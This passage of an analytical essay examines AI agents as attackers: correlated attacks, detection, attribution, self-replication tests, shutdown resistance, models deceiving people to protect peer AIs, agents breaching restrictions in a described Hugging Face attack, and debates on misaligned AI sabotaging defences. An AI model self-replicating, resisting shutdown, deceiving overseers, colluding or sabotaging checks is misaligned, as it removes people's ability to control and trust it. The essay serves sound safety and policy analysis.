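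The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The bad year therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success, and any given year has a thousandth of that, about 0.06%. This is lower than 0.1% because some of the successes fall in the same year. The bad year has one success on average, and a 26% chance of two or more. A year with two or more successes would come about once in 3,800 years with simultaneous attempts, compared with about once in 2 million years with independent ones.

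The agents might also all use the same method, so that they all succeed or all fail.

| How the attempts arrive | Average successes a year | Chance of any success in a year | Average successes in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 at once, with separate outcomes | 0.001 | 0.06% | 1.6 |
| 100 at once, with the same outcome | 0.001 | 0.001% | 100 |

The average number of successes stays the same because each attempt adds 0.01 to it, however the others turn out. Expected damage can still rise, because successes can do more damage when they come together. A country has only so many people who can repair hacked systems, and a company whose suppliers are all offline can't turn to another one. If damage grew with the square of the number of successes in a year, so that ten did 100 times as much damage as one, expected damage would be about twice as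 high in the second row, and 100 times as high in the third, as in the first.

Correlation also makes a record without attempts less reassuring. At an average of 0.1 attempts a year, a decade without any has a probability of about 37% if attempts are independent, so it would be mild evidence that the true rate is lower. The probability is 99% if attempts are simultaneous, so such a decade would be almost no evidence about the rate.

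### Defenders can automate too

Automation also lets defenders work faster and search more systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for unsafe settings in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Software makers are fixing far more flaws. The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Once a company installs a patch, neither criminals nor unprompted agents can exploit the flaw it fixes.

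For now, attackers seem to be gaining more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's computers, while a company may shut itself down by letting an agent change its systems.

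The figures on actual attacks are less clear. At the start of November, officials expected a sharp rise in incidents but hadn't yet seen exploitation increase along with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks using AI. Both can be true if criminals are mainly using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

The evidence so far suggests that speed and scale come mainly from automation, and that most of the observed increase is misuse. Agency's contribution is less visible in these statistics, because it consists of attacks that nobody would have approved and the chance that many of them start at once. Faster patching makes each of those attacks less likely to succeed, but does little to stop them from happening simultaneously.

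## Is an AI agent harder to catch and stop than a person?

When an attack gets past a victim's defences, someone has to notice it, work out who is responsible and stop them, ideally in a way that deters others. Police have long experience of doing this with people. An AI agent can run as several copies and can't be imprisoned. But it needs a working computer, and the company that made it may have a record of every step it took.

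In the expected-harm formula, catching attackers early lowers their chance of success, removing them quickly limits the damage, and fear of getting caught lowers the attempt rate.

### Noticing the attack

A victim is about equally likely to notice an agent directed by a criminal and one acting unprompted, because both leave the same traces. But an agent running at an AI company usually also leaves the company a transcript of its actions, and often of its written reasoning, whereas a human burglar's plans are mostly in the burglar's head.

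These records help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI had records of the attack on Hugging Face but didn't realize what had happened until after Hugging Face had stopped it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, point out that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. People can also run and modify open models with nobody watching. Some models have behaved differently when they recognized a test, or have hidden their reasoning, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

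*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) proposes a warning scale based on a method that intelligence agencies use. The scale lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, self-preservation and taking resources without permission. Level 0 means nobody has observed any of them, and Level 5 means human control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

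The Hugging Face attack came five months later and doesn't fit the scale well. The agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1, the level for behaviour that appears only in research and controlled evaluations. But they also harmed another company, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. A government would need a clearer classification before declaring an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

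### Working out who did it

In 2025, RAND ran four sessions of an exercise about a cyberattack by an unknown attacker (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, someone or something attacks self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected.

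| Suspect | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it from spreading | Vital partner |

Participants considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the goals of the agents, which didn't communicate. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a back channel to China and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate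 attack.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would matter, but not that it would be hard, because the organizers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half and no participant could have worked it out. They also chose to make the attacker an AI that had already spread.

Participants identified some "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A country that takes these steps early relies less on identifying the attacker correctly.

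Motive is a less useful clue when the attacker may be an unprompted agent, but for now investigators should probably still suspect a person first. In the earlier invented example where people delegate half their attempts, agents carry out 0.6 attempts a year, 0.5 of them on a person's orders. An investigator who assumes that someone gave the order is right five times out of six. If unprompted attempts grew a hundredfold, to ten a year, that assumption would be wrong about 95% of the time.

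An attack can also be easier to trace to an agent than to a person. Once OpenAI looked, it could match its own records to the break-in, while governments may argue for years about which country's hackers carried out an attack. But this depends on the developer keeping records and being willing to admit responsibility, and it doesn't work for an agent running on a stranger's computer.

### What could deter an agent?

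*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, points out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and computer-crime laws generally require intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had.

Strong defences can deter, as can the threat of punishment. A thief may leave a bank alone because the vault looks too strong, even if the police are unlikely to catch him. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that strong defences and credible containment plans could similarly deter an AI considering whether to seize power, by making it less certain of success.

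This requires an AI that plans ahead and has something to lose. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks, because it would gain nothing by waiting. Vaid's experiments also give reason for doubt, since many agents copied a cheat they had seen a reviewer reject.

Deterrence is unreliable against some people too, including hackers whose governments protect them and members of apocalyptic cults. Agents therefore differ most from ordinary criminals, who have a lot to lose and are likely to get caught if they persist.

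### Can agents copy themselves or resist shutdown?

An AI agent that can copy itself can be harder to stop than a hacker, who can be jailed, because shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported tests of whether AI agents could break into vulnerable machines and set up working copies of a model on them.

| Model controlling the agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
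|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |

In these tests, Claude and GPT copied the weights of a Qwen model, which anyone can download. To copy themselves, they would first have to steal their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. The tests don't show whether they could do that, or how often an agent would try to copy itself unprompted.

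A successful copy could attack another machine and make further copies. Shutting down one infected computer would then not be enough, according to Euronews (2026). Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a warning from Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI. It also reports an objection from Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

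AISI's Zero Energy test has since weakened part of this objection, because newer models also broke into a hardened network. But Zero Energy had no active defenders either, so the point about monitoring still holds.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who worry more about criminals using agents than about AI going rogue. The ability to self-copy helps both kinds of attacker, so a criminal whose agents have it also becomes harder to stop.

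The number of copies grows if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes about 1.2 attempts per copy at an 81% success rate and about 17 at a 6% rate. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak by removing copies faster than new ones appear, without having to find every copy at once.

Older evidence on replication is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes AISI results from 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at the other tasks involved. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They called the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the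 only two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. Better evidence may be hard to get, since researchers can't responsibly release a dangerous AI on the internet to see whether it spreads.

Whether a model resists shutdown in tests depends heavily on its instructions. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, independently checked a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini could interfere with its own shutdown. When the instructions made the priorities clear, the model allowed the shutdown in all 100 runs. This supports Google DeepMind's view that the earlier resistance came from unclear goals rather than a strong drive to survive, though 100 runs can't rule out a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

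A 2026 study from two Californian universities tested whether models would protect each other. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without being told to, deceived people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems. Fortune (2026) adds that the researchers worry about agents reluctant to recommend a shutdown or report a fault. Nobody has compared people and models in the same test, but almost any criminal will try to avoid prison, so a model that usually accepts a clear shutdown order is easier to stop than a criminal.

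### What an agent can't do without

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI outside human control would depend on.

| Infrastructure | Why an AI would need it | Could a human attacker manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | To run | Yes, unless the attack uses AI |
| Networks | To reach targets and coordinate its copies | Yes, for attacks in person |
| Autonomous robots | To do physical work | Yes |
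| Production | To replace machines that wear out | Yes, for years |
| Power | To run everything else | Yes, for a while |

Gruetzemacher thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate worldwide, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. The list is roughly in order of how much harm shutting each one down would do to everybody else, from data centres (least) to the power supply (most).

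Today's agents have no factories and few robots, so they depend on people to repair servers and keep power stations running. An agent running outside its developer's systems also needs money, stolen access or a willing human sponsor to get computing power, and each of these gives investigators something to trace.

An agent's dependence on data centres gives it a reason not to cause a blackout. A terrorist can prepare to live through an attack on the grid, but an agent that cuts off its own data centre stops running once the backup power runs out. An agent that planned for the long term would have even more reason to spare the people who maintain its hardware, at least until robots could replace them.

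However, an agent will show this restraint only if it cares about continuing to run and understands what it depends on. An agent trying to finish a task might switch off a power line without considering the consequences, or attack a grid on a different continent from the one where it runs. Companies therefore can't rely on an agent's need for electricity to protect the grid.

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

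Gruetzemacher distinguishes two ways for people to lose control of AI. In *adversarial* loss of control, an AI deliberately works against them. *Accidental* loss of control results from how systems and institutions fit together. For example, many agents might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it can't agree to switch it off.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, which automatically disconnect systems when something goes wrong and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

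An adversary adapts, so a quick reset could let it resume where it stopped. Gruetzemacher instead proposes escalating from isolating particular systems to disconnecting networks and finally cutting off power. Each step would need approval from a higher authority and would stay in force until officials had verified that the AI was no longer a threat. Police similarly keep a bomber in custody after defusing the bomb.

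The Hugging Face attack is a small-scale example of how the two types can mix. The agents deliberately got around OpenAI's restrictions, which looks adversarial, but impossible tasks and an unplanned message board also helped cause the attack. A circuit-breaker that cut off the agents' network traffic might have ended it early.

Circuit-breakers are also politically easier than disconnecting a country's networks, because companies can install them now, while plans for disconnection need national-security approval. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

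### How much depends on where the agent is running

Human attackers are sometimes easier to stop than AI agents and sometimes harder, mainly depending on who controls the agent's computers.

| Where the agent is running | Who can stop it | Compared with a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inside its developer's systems | The developer | The agent is easier to stop, once someone notices |
| On rented machines | The hosting company, if someone alerts it | The agent is easier to stop if it has no other copies, and otherwise probably harder |
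| Spread widely | No single organization | The agent is harder to stop |

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that agents have already broken out of their test environments and into other systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical. The evidence for the first row is therefore much better than for the other two.

**Inside its developer's systems.** The developer can halt every run of a model without a warrant or a trial, and lock the model away, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The developer can't do the same to a criminal customer, who can open another account or switch to an open model. A malicious employee is also harder to stop for good, because they keep what they know after the company removes their access. The developer loses much of its advantage if it notices the problem too late, or if the agent has broken into the systems meant to halt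 it.

If an agent runs on rented machines, the hosting company can switch them off but may not know that its customer is an AI. Switching them off ends an agent that has no other copies, whereas a human criminal who loses a rented server still has other computers and accomplices. If the agent does have copies, investigators have nobody to arrest or question about where they are. Deleting the model may achieve little if its weights are public. Defenders have to find the particular agent, including the instructions and notes that keep it working towards a harmful aim. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI controls significant resources before anyone detects it.

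An agent can be harder to remove when it has many copies. Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of finding each copy, a figure invented for illustration. If they find or miss each copy independently, they have only about a 0.6% chance of removing all 100 copies of an agent. A criminal gang can also have many members, but recruiting a person is harder than copying a file, and a captured member may betray the rest. However, a detection method that works on one copy of an agent may work on all of them.

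*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) assesses three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity.

| Option | What it might achieve | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Destroy some of the AI's hardware | Very uncertain effect on computers; huge damage to power supplies; other countries might retaliate with nuclear weapons |
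| Shutting down the internet | Slow the AI's spread and make its copies harder to coordinate | Cripples essential services; probably incomplete; doesn't remove the AI |
| Specialized AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down | Weaken or remove the AI | Nobody has built them; they might fail or escape control themselves |

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The AI tools look more promising than the other two but are highly speculative. Vermeer recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, and emphasizes most the need to prevent such an AI from spreading at all.

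The paper covers only options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions don't apply to an agent that is still in one place. The RAND sources and Gruetzemacher's framework aren't fully independent of each other, because Vermeer co-wrote the report on the exercise and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper.

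Such an AI might be a little easier to stop if a person had deliberately spread it, because police could arrest that person and demand a way to switch it off. This would work only if the person had kept one. In 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. A court later convicted him, but administrators still had to clean the program off their machines.

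## Do shared defences still hold when AI builds and runs them?

The administrators who cleaned up after Morris's program did the work themselves. Defenders now give much of this work to AI, and that is risky if the attacker is also an AI. Hugging Face used a model that the attackers couldn't influence to analyse the attack on its servers, but the outside investigators relied on a model that had taken part in it.

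Several controls, such as sequence checks on DNA orders and separated networks, work against both people and AI agents. But this assumes that the attacker is outside the control and trying to get past it. If AI systems design and run more of these controls, a misaligned AI could be one of the systems designing or running them.

### Protecting the target, whoever attacks it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defences that mostly don't depend on who is attacking. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, places the main defences where the harm occurs rather than inside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but a mail filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of measures, such as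 better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure, to protect against misaligned AI.

In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare resilience with *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can get capable AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has been very costly, but it has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent ingredient, and they estimate that new capabilities become publicly available within a few months at most. They would rather improve screening of synthetic-biology orders and track dangerous materials, which would help "regardless of whether biorisks are from AI".

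In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask how society can reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Society can discourage harmful uses, stop them from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. This framework fits the expected-harm formula well, since these responses roughly amount to lowering the attempt rate, the chance of success, or the damage per success. One of the paper's three examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, so the researchers aren't considering only human attackers.

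Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition will be rough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences today. Strengthening them requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government isn't good at. They admit this makes it tempting to restrict a few AI companies instead, since the president can do that alone. These are reasons to doubt that governments will build the defences in time, but they apply whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

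### Would a superhuman AI be sure to win?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends resilience under assumptions much less favourable to it. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers AI 2027, a scenario published three months earlier by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. In the scenario's worse ending, a company called OpenBrain and the US government trust a superintelligent AI that is secretly misaligned. By 2030 that AI's successor, Consensus-1, controls most of the world's industry. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

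Buterin accepts the scenario's rate of progress for the sake of argument. He objects that it gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in our buildings.

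In his biological argument, he roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), near the top of his estimated range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so the disease would die out or barely persist, but a tenfold reduction would leave it spreading. The claim about measles therefore depends on most of his assumptions holding, though weaker defences would still slow an outbreak and save lives.

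Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder will find many flaws at first, but once everyone has one, developers can fix flaws before releasing their software. He supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he got the trend by asking an AI tool to survey the evidence, so it deserves little weight. His better argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

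Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, as a defence against a superhumanly persuasive AI. He doubts that everyone could have one within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, officials and key company staff.

Buterin thinks a war fought with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences, and he doesn't promise that humans would win. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking. He also says success depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not run all the local authorities in charge of physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier.

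### When the attacker supplies the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the scenario would be left to build the defences Buterin describes. By 2028 the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their competitors. Their AIs invent the new medicines and would also have to invent the wearable device that protects people from infections. An AI planning a biological attack would make sure the device didn't work.

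In the same discussion, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues more generally that all the best defences would come from AI, and all the best AIs would be allied. If a particular defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski thinks Buterin's argument needs a world with many more independent centres of power than the scenario has. Even hundreds of AI companies might not be enough, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

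Demski also argues that a superintelligence could beat any defence because it would find a better plan than any we can imagine, but that claim is hard to test. The objection about who supplies the defences is much narrower and doesn't require such a plan, since even an ordinary employee who designs a bank's alarm system can leave one window out of it.

Kokotajlo also disagrees with Buterin about what kind of defence to prefer. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people. Kokotajlo replies that we deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. He adds that defences which prevent a sudden massacre may not prevent defeat. Even with an unhackable power grid, France would still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest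 economies.

Kokotajlo concedes that he expects a real conflict to be messier than his scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. He also shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI.

### Would people notice?

Tom Davidson asks whether an AI could withhold a crucial defence without revealing that it is misaligned. Suppose OpenBrain's staff separately ask their AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts suggest an excellent project that the AI left out, the staff have some evidence of misalignment. They could then train the AI not to withhold ideas, which might also remove the misalignment.

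Kokotajlo answers with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to adopt rules that stop its leaders from gaining unaccountable power. If outside experts listed the ten best rules, he thinks OpenAI might well be following none of them. Nobody treats this as proof of bad intent, because reasonable people disagree about which rules matter. An AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. A few employees would be suspicious but couldn't convince the rest.

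Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks the analogy understates the staff's power. He argues that OpenAI would probably respond if almost all of civil society and the US government pressed it for reform, and that a whole company pressing its own AI is closer to that situation. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company that distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust it and worry about terrorists and China instead. Davidson admits that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort his test requires.

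They both think that detection depends on whether people are looking for sabotage, and they differ mainly on how likely people are to look. The kind of defence also matters. A building manager can test an air filter by counting the particles that get through, whichever AI designed it. Nobody can run a comparable test on a list of research priorities, because the AI may have left out an idea that no human has had. Checking makes sabotage harder, especially for an AI that is only somewhat more capable than its inspectors, but Thane Ruthenis warns in the same discussion that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the tools we use to check its work.

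### How far behind can a trustworthy rival be?

A rival company with a trustworthy AI could supply the missing defences. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be too long, because AI would be improving so fast that the leader could find attacks the rival hadn't thought of or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects that making its AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than three months.

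Davidson thinks six months is fine, since building robots, factories and filters takes years for both attackers and defenders. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one, because a single trustworthy AI among several would be very valuable.

Which of them is right may depend on the type of attack. In AISI's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few months, so a short lag can matter a lot in cyberattacks, which need no factories. The test doesn't show whether a slightly weaker model could have defended the network. Davidson's argument is stronger for attacks that need physical equipment, and strongest for defences that people have already installed, because an air filter already in place works even if trustworthy AIs fall behind.

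### Who controls the defence

A shared defence protects equally against all attackers only if none of them controls it, and the dispute depends on that condition. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's organization, makes a similar point by comparing ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. Gmail doesn't have to worry that its spam filter will plot against it, but an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its own employees might be spies.

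| Attacker | Who controls the defences | Do they still work against the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's agent or an escaped agent, with no influence over the defences | The defenders | Yes, as well as they would against a person with the same capability |
| A misaligned agent among several rivals | Different companies and governments, using different AIs | Partly, if some of those AIs are trustworthy and close behind |
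| A misaligned agent that its developer and government trust | Largely the attacker | Only where people, or systems outside its control, can check or run them |

Most of today's evidence concerns AI that attacks from outside the defences. OpenAI's agents, for example, didn't run Hugging Face's security, so Hugging Face could lock them out. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works well in such cases. The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against a superintelligence.

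Several AIs can check each other's work, but only if they don't all share the same fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has to pass three barriers, each designed by a different company's AI, and that each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned and leaving a gap. If the AIs' faults are independent, the chance of a gap in all three barriers is 0.1%. If similar training makes the AIs become misaligned together, as Demski fears, that chance is 10%.

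Finnveden expects that misaligned rival AIs could also agree to overthrow humanity and share what they gain. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't side with humans against the others, since people, unlike an AI planning a coup, can offer rewards backed by law. An AI that didn't want much more than it already had might accept a modest reward. Finnveden supports offering such deals but thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough and might not be able to tell which AI was being honest.

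In the Hugging Face attack, a few agents considered reporting the others to a human, but none did. This is a small reason for pessimism, though most of those agents were copies of the same model and nobody had offered them anything for reporting. Companies could make reporting easier by giving AIs a safe way to do it.

In the third case, the attacker is an agent that its developer and government trust, and building more defences can increase the risk. In the earlier invented example, every attempt had a 1% chance of success. Suppose a new defence cuts people's chance to 0.1%, but running it gives the agents access that raises theirs to 10%.

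| | People's successes a year | Agents' successes a year | Total | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 9% |
| Defence that the agents don't control | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9% |
| Defence that the agents run | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 91% |

The defence that the agents run stops nine-tenths of people's successful attacks without reducing the total at all.

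People can betray a defence from the inside too. A corrupt security chief can switch off an alarm, and a company's leaders could give the AI that runs a country's defences a secret loyalty to themselves. An AI with its own agency could betray the defence without any human traitor. AI also makes a familiar precaution less reliable. Banks make two employees approve a large payment because they are unlikely to both be dishonest. But copies of one model might write a security program, review it and watch it for signs of trouble, and if they share the same faults, the extra checks may add little protection.

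The likelihood of the third case depends partly on how readily people trust AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The study is good evidence that people adopt AI quickly, but checking a treatment plan with a chatbot requires much less trust than letting AI run a country's defences.

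### Resilience alongside alignment

After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), presenting their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected defence and argued that it "must become central".

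They keep alignment in their "broad portfolio of defenses", and they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time and that institutions need serious reform before they can do what resilience requires. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which is how Kokotajlo's scenario produces a superintelligence. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can easily verify success and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If that gap lasts, people will keep doing much of the choosing and judging of defences, and an AI will have fewer chances to control those defences.

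Kapoor and Narayanan had already identified in their original essay where their advice might go wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three, which include early warning systems and whistleblower protections, to help whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes publishing capable models and spreading regulation across competing agencies. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course.

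Buterin draws nearly the opposite lesson about that fourth group. He thinks defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one AI gets far ahead of all the others, so he sees spreading capable AI widely as part of the protection. Kokotajlo agrees that treating open models as simply bad is becoming riskier. Open models can be misused, but they can also give a defender like Hugging Face an AI that the attacker doesn't run.
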